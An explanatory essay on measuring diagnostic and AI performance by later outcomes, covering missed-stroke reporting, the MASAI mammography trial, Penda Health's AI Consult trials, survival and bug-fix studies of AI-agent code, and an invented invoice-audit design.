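A doctor can still learn from a single case. Dhaliwal and Shojania argue that news about their own patients motivates clinicians more than figures for a whole population. A doctor who learns that her hospital's doctors are diagnosing spinal abscesses late doesn't know from that what to do about the next 80-year-old with back pain. If she reviews her own cases, she might find that she examines such patients too briefly or relies too much on fever as a warning sign.

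The argument that such feedback improves diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for it. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, a study based partly on interviews, explored how emergency clinicians responded to feedback on their pneumonia diagnoses. They described the diagnosis as uncertain and sometimes less urgent than deciding how to treat patients and where to send them. One said that doctors often treat patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". Another said that, given one patient's risk factors, they would probably have treated her for pneumonia even if her X-ray had been clear. Doctors who think this way may not see a corrected diagnosis as a reason to act differently. The interviews help explain how clinicians respond to feedback, but they can't show whether it makes later diagnoses more accurate.

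Khan and colleagues report that experts have called for systematic feedback on diagnostic performance, but that clinicians have little time, support or incentive to use it. They also say that nothing should be added to clinicians' workload without strong evidence, and it is fair to hold feedback to the same standard.

A doctor who hears only about her misses has a reason to scan more patients but never learns how many scans were unnecessary. Telling her what happened to a random sample of her patients, including those she admitted or treated for a serious disease, would give her a more balanced picture. Such feedback is more practical for pneumonia than for strokes after dizziness, which our imaginary emergency doctor would see about once in five years.

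### Should the results be public?

Newman-Toker, one of SPADE's developers, argued in 2025 that public reporting and financial incentives should focus on diagnostic outcomes. He would have hospitals use process measures, such as whether a doctor performed a particular examination, to improve their own work. Death and serious disability are hard to dispute, whereas reviewers often disagree about what a doctor should have done. He thinks standardised outcome measures would make institutions straightforward to compare.

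His best precedent is the diagnosis of heart attacks. He argues that new tests, chest pain protocols, and quality measures tied to regulation and payment have brought the share of missed cases down to 1% to 2%. By his figures, emergency departments miss strokes about 11 times as often. This precedent is encouraging, but the changes happened together, so we can't tell from it how much the quality measures contributed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that doctors test many people at low risk of heart attack. Some of the success may therefore have come from more testing rather than better diagnosis, and public pressure over missed strokes could encourage the same over-testing of patients with dizziness.

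A hospital could lower its published rate of missed strokes even more easily by changing diagnosis codes. Suppose it sends home 10,000 patients with a code for harmless dizziness and 20 have a stroke. If its doctors start coding the 1,000 most worrying patients as having "weakness" instead, and 8 of the strokes occur in that group, the published rate falls from 20 to about 13 per 10,000, though no patient's care has changed. Auditors could watch for sudden changes in the use of codes, or define the measure by the patient's complaint on arrival, which the doctor has less reason to alter.

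Rankings would also depend heavily on luck. Suppose all 967 emergency departments in the Medicare test of the Johns Hopkins measure had 400 eligible discharges each and the same true stroke rate of 0.2%, or 0.8 expected strokes per department. By chance alone, about 435 departments would have no strokes and about 46 would have three or more. Those 46 would have observed rates at least 3.75 times the average, although they were no worse than the rest.

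Statisticians deal with this by pulling extreme results towards the average. A common estimate of a department's rate relative to the average is

(1 + *vd*) / (1 + *vx*)

where *d* is the number of strokes observed, *x* is the number expected, and *v* is the variance of the true relative rates across departments. If *v* is 0.25, which means that departments typically differ from the average by about half, a department with three strokes gets an estimate of about 1.5 times the average instead of 3.75. This is fairer, but it also makes most departments look alike, so patients would learn little from it when choosing a hospital.

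In 2018, Dhaliwal and Shojania warned against high-stakes comparisons, and their warning still seems right for single emergency departments. Publishing results for large health systems, which have enough events to compare, is easier to defend, particularly if their scan and admission rates are published too. Systems whose patients tend to go to other hospitals afterwards would still look better than they should, unless the figures include admissions at every hospital.

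Going into 2026, official bodies mostly measured diagnostic safety in ways other than counting misses found later. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality offers a standard format for reporting diagnostic safety events and a guide, Measure Dx, for organisations setting up their own measurement. The UK's National Health Service measures time to diagnosis for cancer, which Newman-Toker credits with reducing delays. The Johns Hopkins measure, which the National Quality Forum has evaluated, comes closer to an official count of later misses. But in October 2025, Khan and colleagues found few, if any, external incentives for health care organisations to adopt measures that make diagnosis safer, so hospitals had little outside pressure to act on such a count.

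## Judging medical AI by what happens to patients afterwards

The easiest way to test an AI tool that suggests diagnoses is to compare its answers with a doctor's, or with the diagnosis in the patient's record. This is a weak test because the tool and the doctor can miss the same disease. Dr Brook, the invented emergency doctor, recognised 12 of the 20 strokes among her dizzy patients. Comparison with her diagnoses would give a perfect score to a tool that copied them all and missed the same eight strokes, but would count eight false alarms against a tool that recognised all 20. Later stroke admissions would reveal only two of the eight strokes she missed, but her own records would reveal none of them.

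*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, built from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to hospital. Each language model received the information on record at admission, such as symptoms, vital signs and scan reports, and had to list the patient's diagnoses. The researchers scored the lists against the diagnoses the hospital billed for the emergency visit. They separately examined six conditions in which delay is dangerous, including stroke, heart attack and sepsis. The comparison of the models with each other and with a clinician is rough, because the researchers scored the clinician and two of the models on smaller samples.

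| | Share of recorded dangerous conditions named | Share of warnings that matched the record |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician working from the same records | 78% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 25–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 25–28% |
| Small model trained on recorded diagnoses | 54% | 78% |

The small model's warnings usually matched the record, but it named barely half of the dangerous conditions. When the researchers counted only conditions that the evidence at admission clearly supported, it named 85%, which means that much of the shortfall came from dangers nobody had yet confirmed. Li and colleagues conclude that training on recorded diagnoses "rewards silence wherever confirmation is absent". For example, when a doctor has good reason to suspect a heart attack but rules it out with a test, her suspicion never appears in the billing record.

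On the benchmark's main overall score, the small model got 0.51 and the clinician 0.31, which is a good reason to doubt that the score measures diagnostic skill. Claude warned of a dangerous condition in 46 of 200 visits, and only 14 of the 200 had one on record, so at least 32 of its warnings counted as false. Some of those could have been diagnoses the doctors missed, but the benchmark can't identify them because it doesn't follow patients after the visit. It also leaves out everyone the doctors sent home.

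### Cancers that appear after a clear mammogram

An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Here the screening is the index visit and the interval cancer is the outcome event. Some tumours grow quickly after the scan, so many interval cancers are not misses. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

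The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the 7% with the highest scores, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

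| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results a year before the interval-cancer results. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and hardly any more false alarms. These results could not show whether the women were better off, because some breast cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding more of those only leads to unnecessary treatment. The extra cancers included 23 at the in situ stage, before a tumour has invaded the surrounding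 tissue, although none was of the lowest grade.

A higher detection rate could also hide dangerous misses. Most mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of two, so a cancer that the AI scored as low-risk had one less chance of being noticed. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the standard group. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely to turn up as interval cancers. The difference could be due to chance, but only follow-up could show whether more lobular cancers had gone undetected in the AI group.

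Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026) that the interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because the AI saves so much reading time, the researchers had set out to show only that it was not much worse. They chose a *non-inferiority margin* of 20%, which meant that the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20. It did, but by a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21.

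ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction in later cancers, which is more than the trial established. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 against 59, but by the same approximation that could be chance too. The trial is good evidence that radiologists can use this system to do much less reading without missing many more cancers. It is weaker evidence that the system prevents any misses.

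The results also suggest that most of the 76 extra cancers found by screening with AI would otherwise have stayed undetected until at least the next screening. If all of them would have come to light before then, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33 fewer. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. The next round of screening should help to show whether the AI found cancers early, because if it did, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

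The same doubt affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the group without AI, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement came from the extra detections.

The trial took nearly five years from the first mammogram to the published results. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100,000 women because interval cancers are so rare. Two years of follow-up ended in December 2024, and the researchers allowed another six months for new cases to reach the cancer registry. Two years is a short follow-up for breast cancer. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that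 the trial has not evaluated long-term outcomes.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and an internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, during the visit, but the officer still makes every decision. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow mark means it found a moderate concern, and a red alert interrupts the officer until they acknowledge it.

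*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda had randomly given about half of its officers the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The panel found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main study period. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

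Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Unplanned return visits to Penda were about equally common, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

These results are compatible, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the diagnosis is wrong. The published figures imply that reviewers saw a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool, far more than the share of patients who still felt unwell. The tool prevented roughly one error in 18 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have left a patient unwell on day eight, preventing them would lower the share of unwell patients by only 0.3 percentage points. Confirming even the observed difference of 0.5 points would take about 25,000 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula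 used earlier for trials of dizziness care. Penda reached fewer than 8,000 in each, because about 60% of patients did not respond to the call.

The chart reviews may also have exaggerated the improvement. Reviewers could judge only what the officers wrote, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, they wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for officers without the tool. Reviewers often disagreed about which visits contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23).

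Some outcomes can make worse care look better. Among patients whom reviewers judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those judged to have received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more likely to go elsewhere if they felt they hadn't got the medicines they needed. If a tool led officers to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, more patients might go elsewhere, and a hospital that treated those visits as a sign of error would conclude that the tool was doing harm.

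In a later trial of AI Consult, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them. Two doctors who did not know the patient's group then judged each reported event.

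Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups; one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Doctors reviewed 2,000 of the charts and again rated both diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool.

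The trial did not show that the tool helps patients, but it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was a lot to expect. With their allowance for similarities among patients seen by the same officer, confirming a 23% reduction would take about 20,000 patients in each group. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, by their estimate, and newer models would have replaced GPT-4o before such a trial ended.

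Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day. If she had, a 14-day follow-up might have found the child no worse and recorded the visit as a success.

### When a warning prevents the harm it predicts

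Later outcomes can also mislead once doctors act on a tool's warnings. If a warning leads to treatment that works, the predicted harm does not occur, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose a tool flags 100 of every 1,000 patients as likely to become seriously ill. Without the warnings, 40 of those 100 would become ill, as would 10 of the other 900. If doctors act on the warnings, they prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

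| | Doctors do not see the warnings | Doctors see the warnings and act |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who become seriously ill | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who become seriously ill | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Total | 50 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |

In the first column, the tool's positive predictive value is 40% and it catches 40 of the 50 cases. In the second, the same tool appears to have a positive predictive value of 10% and to catch only half of the cases. More effective treatment makes the tool look worse. If a developer retrained the tool on records from the second column, the new version would give too little weight to the signs that had led doctors to save people.

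Randomisation avoids the problem because nobody has to decide whether a particular warning was right. If chance determines whose doctors see the warnings, the two groups should start with about the same risk. The difference between their totals, 50 and 20, then measures how much illness the warnings prevented. In MASAI, likewise, nobody can know whether a removed tumour would have become dangerous, but the researchers could still compare the number of interval cancers in the two groups.

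Penda also ran AI Consult for the officers who did not have access to it, recording the alerts without showing them, which makes it possible to see what happens when nobody acts on a warning. One patient in this group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts, if shown, might have prevented the problem in three of the group's five patient safety reports.

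Those cases are less persuasive than they sound, because about 40% of all visits in that group ended with at least one red alert, so two of any five visits would be expected to have one. The alerts in the three cases did concern the problem that led to the report, but the reviewers already knew what had gone wrong. A stronger test would compare later harm after silent red alerts and after silent green ones, across all the visits.

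A randomised comparison also includes the effect of clinicians ignoring the tool. In the first month at Penda, officers who could see the alerts left almost as many red ones unresolved as officers who could not, and made only 6% fewer diagnostic errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster and coached the officers to use it. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to about 20%, and the reduction in errors rose to 16%.

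Researchers lose the protection of randomisation if they count only the patients on whom doctors chose to use a tool. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, discusses a trial of a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart disease. Doctors used it less over time. In an analysis that took account of which patients they had examined with it, detection of heart failure was 2.3 times as high as in the control group. This could be a real benefit, but doctors may also have used the device mainly on patients they already suspected of having heart problems. The figure counts only diagnoses, so it does not show whether finding more heart failure led to fewer hospital admissions or deaths.

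## Following AI-written code after it is accepted

Software projects already keep the kind of record a hospital would need to track every patient after discharge. Most use a program called Git, which stores each change with its date, its author and the exact lines it added or removed. If someone alters an added line a year later, Git can still show which change added it. Crossover is rarely a problem, because later changes to a project's code usually go into the same *repository*, the project's store of files and their history.

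An AI coding agent usually delivers its work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that other people can review. A maintainer who accepts the pull request *merges* it, adding the changes to the project's main code. This step corresponds to sending the patient home. Developers may later undo the change (a *revert*), repair a fault in it (a *follow-up fix*), alter it for another reason or leave it alone. *Code survival* is how long a merged line stays unchanged.

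The record is least reliable about who wrote the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, used AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests attributed to five coding agents based on signs such as the account that opened them. The researchers inspected 325 merged pull requests and found that the agent had written a substantial part of the code in 89%, while a person had written all of it in 6%. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers estimated that 5.5% of the supposedly human pull requests showed signs of AI authorship. Code that a developer pasted in from a chatbot would leave no such sign. These labeling errors probably make agent and human code look more alike than they are.

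### Tracing a bug back to its source

A look-back analysis of code starts from a bug fix and searches for the change that introduced the bug. The standard tool is the SZZ algorithm, named after its inventors' initials. Suppose an agent's pull request, merged in March, includes a line that calculates a delivery date. In June, a developer corrects the line because it gives the wrong date at the end of a month. SZZ takes the lines that the June fix removed or altered, finds the change that last modified each one before the fix, and identifies the March pull request as the source.

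If a colleague had renamed a variable in that line in April, the basic version of SZZ would identify the April change instead. If the June fix had only added a missing check, it would not have changed any existing lines, so SZZ would have no line to trace.

Rahman and colleagues collected earlier measurements of such errors. Code that developers had only reorganised makes up 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flags as the source of a bug. Up to 15% of bug fixes contain unrelated changes, which SZZ traces as if they were part of the fix. Switching the method Git uses to compare two versions of a file changes SZZ's result for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

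A look-back analysis also requires data on how much code each group wrote. If SZZ traces 40 of 100 bugs to agents, that is a good result for agents that wrote half of the code and a bad one for agents that wrote a tenth of it. The main studies of agent code avoid this problem by following the code forward from the merge.

### How long merged code survives

Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. The pull requests were merged by the end of July 2025, and the researchers tracked each line until it changed or 2025 ended. Most lines had not changed by then, so their full lifespans are unknown. Survival analysis can still use these lines by counting each one as at risk of change for as long as it was observed. Medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

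The result is usually a *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast two groups have the event among those that have not yet had it. Suppose that 10,000 human lines are still unchanged one morning and 20 of them change that day. With a hazard ratio of 1.5, we would expect 30 of 10,000 unchanged agent lines to change on the same day, and with a ratio of 0.5 we would expect 10. If the ratio stays constant, then

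*S*ₐ(*t*) = *S*ₕ(*t*)^HR

where *S*ₐ(*t*) and *S*ₕ(*t*) are the shares of agent and human lines still unchanged after time *t*, and HR is the hazard ratio.

Agent code lasted slightly longer than human code. The researchers compared code within the same repository, gave each pull request equal weight, and found a hazard ratio of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end of the study, 34.5% of human lines and 28.0% of agent lines had changed, close to the 30% that the formula predicts for agent lines (1 − 0.655^0.83). Most of the difference came from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, which work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews. The ratio was 0.95 for Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, and 0.91 overall when every line counted equally. Both of these results could be due to chance.

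The ratio fell from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.65 after three months. If developers were merging agent code and then hurriedly replacing it, the early ratio should have been well above 1. But these figures count every edit, and developers often change working code to add a feature. A hospital would have the same problem if it counted every later visit as a missed diagnosis. A line may also last because its fault has not yet been found or because nobody uses that part of the program, rather than because it works.

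Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified each later change by purpose, using its description and the files it touched. The hazard ratio for all edits, comparing agent lines with human lines, was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the two changed at similar rates. For corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

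This is better evidence of error than survival alone, but the confidence interval only just excludes 1, and the result depends on how bug fixes are identified. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with a person's labels on 100 changes. But when Rahman and colleagues tried a similar design on their own data, the corrective ratio was 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with labels from language models. Either result could be due to chance. Linking a fix to the lines it replaced also introduces some of SZZ's errors, such as counting unrelated edits bundled into the fix.

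Xia and Miller found large differences between projects. Agent-written lines tended to change sooner, relative to human-written lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. Those projects may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that more review would have prevented the changes.

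### Verified fixes and reverts

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used a method much like an electronic trigger followed by chart review. For each merged pull request, they searched the next 30 days for another in the same repository that was labelled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change with almost every update. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each pair and decided whether the second pull request repaired something the first had introduced. One of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 54 of the 60 fixes the model had confirmed.

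Of 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 1,032 (22.9%) had a possible fix, and 203 (4.5%) had a verified one. The search therefore had a positive predictive value of about 20%, close to the 20.9% for the primary care trigger that flagged unplanned admissions. Counting every possible fix as an error would have made the estimated error rate about five times as high.

The comparison with people covers a shorter period in which the researchers had data on both groups.

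| | Agent merges | Human merges |
|---|---|---|
| Merges followed for 30 days | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| With a verified fix | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges, with a confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. At the human rate, we would expect about 47 of the 2,012 agent merges to need a fix, 27 fewer than the 74 that did. Each fix after a human merge means that a person made a mistake, whereas the background strokes in the dizziness studies were coincidences. All 74 agent fixes therefore point to errors, apart from the few that the model misjudged, and the excess of 27 roughly measures how much worse the agents did than people.

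Some of the gap could come from differences in who looks for faults. The agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent merges. A developer with an agent may have it repair small faults that would otherwise wait for months. The search also misses repairs made in a different file or after day 30, so 4.5% probably underestimates how many merges contained a fault.

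A revert should be stronger evidence of an error than an ordinary edit, because somebody decided to undo the work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and reported revert rates of 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate.

These figures measure reverts only indirectly. Kraishan searched for any later change that had a revert-style message and touched the pull request's most-changed file. Such a change may have undone someone else's work, and a frequently edited file will have more of them regardless of who wrote the original code. The human pull requests also came from 810 repositories that contained fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests, so Codex's rate may be low partly because its pull requests came from less active projects.

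### A company where fixes and features both rose

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, with labels on those it attributed to AI. For each pull request merged after the order, they checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for their size.

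| Author's next pull requests, within 7 days | Usual rate | Increase after an AI-labelled merge |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bug fix | 45.5% | 5.3 points |
| At least one new feature | 58.0% | 4.8 points |

From the first row alone, AI-written code would seem to need more repairs. The second row is a *placebo outcome*, or negative control, like heart attacks in the studies of dizziness. A fault in the merged code should lead to a bug fix but gives its author no particular reason to start a new feature. Since both rose by about the same amount, the most likely explanation is that developers were busier with everything in the weeks when they used AI. He and colleagues estimate the remaining difference at 0.3 points, slightly less than simple subtraction gives, and it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.78).

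The placebo shows that the rise in fixes is poor evidence of faulty code, but not that the AI-written code was as good as the rest. A difference of 0.3 points with that *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is larger than the 1.3-point gap between agents and people in the study of verified fixes. That gap would shrink to about 0.7 points here, because nearly half of the merges had a bug fix soon afterwards anyway and an extra one would not change how they were counted. He and colleagues could not remove unrelated fixes because they did not know which files each fix had touched, and they call the result suggestive. The check also leaves out repairs by anyone other than the original author.

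The company's reverts are similarly hard to interpret. Allowing for differences between developers, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts became a smaller share of pull requests. But the share of pull requests that received any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

### Why the same code can give opposite answers

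Survival studies disagree partly because they count different things. In this invented example, an agent and a group of developers each added 10,000 lines in ten pull requests.

| | Lines added | Lines later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: one very large pull request | 9,100 | 0 |
| Agent: nine small pull requests of 100 lines | 900 | 360 |
| Developers: ten pull requests of 1,000 lines | 10,000 | 2,000 |

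Overall, 3.6% of the agent's lines of code have changed, compared with 20% of the developers'. But 40% of the lines have changed in nine of the agent's ten pull requests, and none have changed in the tenth, which is much larger. The average per pull request is therefore 36% for the agent and 20% for the developers. Someone deciding whether to accept the agent's next pull request would learn more from this average, because it describes a typical pull request.

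Another choice affects how certain the answer seems. Suppose the developers' 10,000 lines come from ten repositories with 1,000 lines each, and in two of the repositories somebody runs a formatting tool that alters every line. Again 20% of the lines have changed. If we treat them as 10,000 independent events, the margin of error is 0.8 percentage points. In reality only ten independent things could have happened, one per repository, and the margin is about 25 points. In general, the margin of error is too small by a factor of

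√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of lines in each repository and *ρ* is how strongly their fates are linked, from 0 for unrelated lines to 1 for lines that always change together. With *m* at 1,000 and *ρ* at 1, the factor is about 32. *Clustering* the errors by repository means calculating them in a way that allows for this link.

Both problems affect the evidence on Devin. In their November 2026 reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the survival comparison, varying how they tracked lines, which files they included, what they counted as a change, and whether they compared code within repositories or across all of them. Of these versions, 44 were about Devin, and 22 of those compared its code with human code across all repositories.

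| How the errors were calculated | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Clustered by pull request | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Clustered by repository | 3 | 18 | 1 |

The rows have the same estimates and differ only in uncertainty. To see how many "sooner" results chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels showing who wrote each pull request and repeated the analyses 500 times. The three "sooner" results from the real labels were no more than they would expect from shuffled ones.

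One Devin pull request of 36,537 lines contained 41.7% of all the lines attributed to Devin, and very few of its lines changed later. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally, and 1.42 when that pull request was left out. It was 1.19 when that pull request was included but each pull request had equal weight. None of these ratios is clearly different from 1 when standard errors are clustered by repository.

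None of the 22 comparisons within repositories found a clear difference between Devin's code and human code either. Only 31 repositories contained both, so the main comparison could reliably detect only about a threefold difference. Devin's code might be noticeably worse or better than human code without it showing in these data. The evidence on the supervised agents is firmer. Their code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, which is more than chance would explain, although much of this comes from Copilot.

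Some of the choices were mistakes. Tracking a line by its position in the file records false changes, because inserting a line near the top moves every line below it. In a hand-checked sample, weighted to represent the full data, only 36% of the changes recorded this way were real. In the reanalysis, including third-party code and machine-generated files, which projects replace in bulk, raised the share of human lines that had changed from 25.0% to 46.5%. Agent code contained few such files, so including them made it look far more durable than human code.

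### Which later events point to an error

An edit alone is weak evidence that the code was wrong. In the reanalysis, 18.8% of developers' alterations to the text of a line changed only its spacing. Even a change described as a "fix" may not repair a defect. In one project, a fix to "code style" reformatted 128 lines that Devin had written so that they would pass an automatic style check, and keyword rules counted it as the repair of a defect.

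Verified fixes are the best evidence of errors among the outcomes studied so far, because a person or a model has read both changes and judged that the later one repairs the earlier one. A revert is good evidence if it identifies the change it undoes, although a team may revert working code because it has postponed a feature.

A security flaw is an error even if no one has exploited it, but existing studies mostly search for flaws in newly added code rather than track whether they later cause harm. Xia and Miller ran automatic scanners on each change and found 1.14 times as many security warnings per line in agent code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Kraishan searched for a smaller set of risky patterns and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The two studies used different tools and units, and both counted warnings, some of which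 will be false alarms. To measure later outcomes, researchers would have to count vulnerabilities that people reported or exploited after the merge and trace each one to the change that introduced it.

All of these measures depend on somebody noticing the fault, because Git records only what people or agents decide to change. If a program gives a customer the wrong answer and nobody investigates, the repository looks just as it would if the code were correct. Companies could find some of these failures if they linked records of crashes, outages and customer complaints to the code changes responsible.

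Most of the agents in these studies are also old. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Kraishan and both papers by Rahman and colleagues used AIDev, whose agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Their samples therefore overlap and don't cover any agent released since. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 and the company's to April 2026, but both include work by earlier versions of the agents. Results can differ even within AIDev's few months. Among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025, Devin's lines had a hazard ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.95 over the whole period, though only 133 of its pull requests were that recent.

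## Designing later-outcome checks for other work done by AI agents

Git records every later change to a program. Most other work that people give to AI agents, such as billing or answering customers, leaves no such record unless somebody plans one. The plan can closely follow the medical studies, as an invented example shows.

A wholesaler uses an AI agent to turn delivery records and price agreements into invoices. The wholesaler sends 20,000 invoices in a quarter, and nobody in the office can tell whether one is right without redoing the work.

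### Following 20,000 invoices

The company must first name the mistake it is looking for and a later event that the mistake would cause. Here the mistake is a wrong amount, and the event is a dispute from the customer. Late payment would be a worse choice, because customers pay late for many reasons. Disputes can still miss undercharges, because customers have little reason to report them.

For each invoice, the company records the version of the agent that produced it, including the model, instructions and tools. It also keeps the agent's source data and records anyone who later changes the invoice. This information is easy to save at the time but may be impossible to recover later. Three major models came out during He and colleagues' study of a software company, but the usage logs didn't record which model each developer used, so the researchers couldn't tell when anyone had switched.

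To set the observation window, the company checks how long customers took to complain about old invoices that it knows were wrong. Suppose nearly all complained within 60 days. In that window, customers dispute 120 of the agent's 20,000 invoices.

Some customers dispute correct invoices, so the company needs a baseline without the mistake. It picks another 4,000 of the agent's invoices at random, and accountants recalculate every one and correct any errors before the invoices are sent. Customers dispute 10 of these, or 50 per 20,000, so the excess is 120 − 50 = 70 disputes. Random selection matters because accountants left to choose might pick the largest invoices, which customers may dispute more often anyway. Because the baseline is based on only 10 disputes, the excess could be from about 30 to 110.

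Disputes about damaged goods can serve as a negative control, because the agent does not affect how the goods are shipped. If these disputes are more common among the 20,000 invoices than among the audited ones, the two groups probably differ in their customers or products, and the agent's errors may not explain the whole excess.

Next, an accountant reviews a random 60 of the 120 disputed invoices, recalculating each amount before reading the customer's complaint. She finds that 33 are wrong, which implies 66 errors among the 120. This estimate is close to the excess of 70, although it doesn't depend on the baseline.

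Finally, she checks a random 500 of the 19,880 invoices that nobody disputed and finds 5 errors.

| | Invoices | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 120 | 60 | 33 | 66 |
| Not disputed | 19,880 | 500 | 5 | 199 |
| All | 20,000 | 560 | 38 | 265 |

Disputes therefore reveal about a quarter of the errors (66 of 265). The agent gets about 1.3% of invoices wrong, four times the rate estimated from disputes alone.

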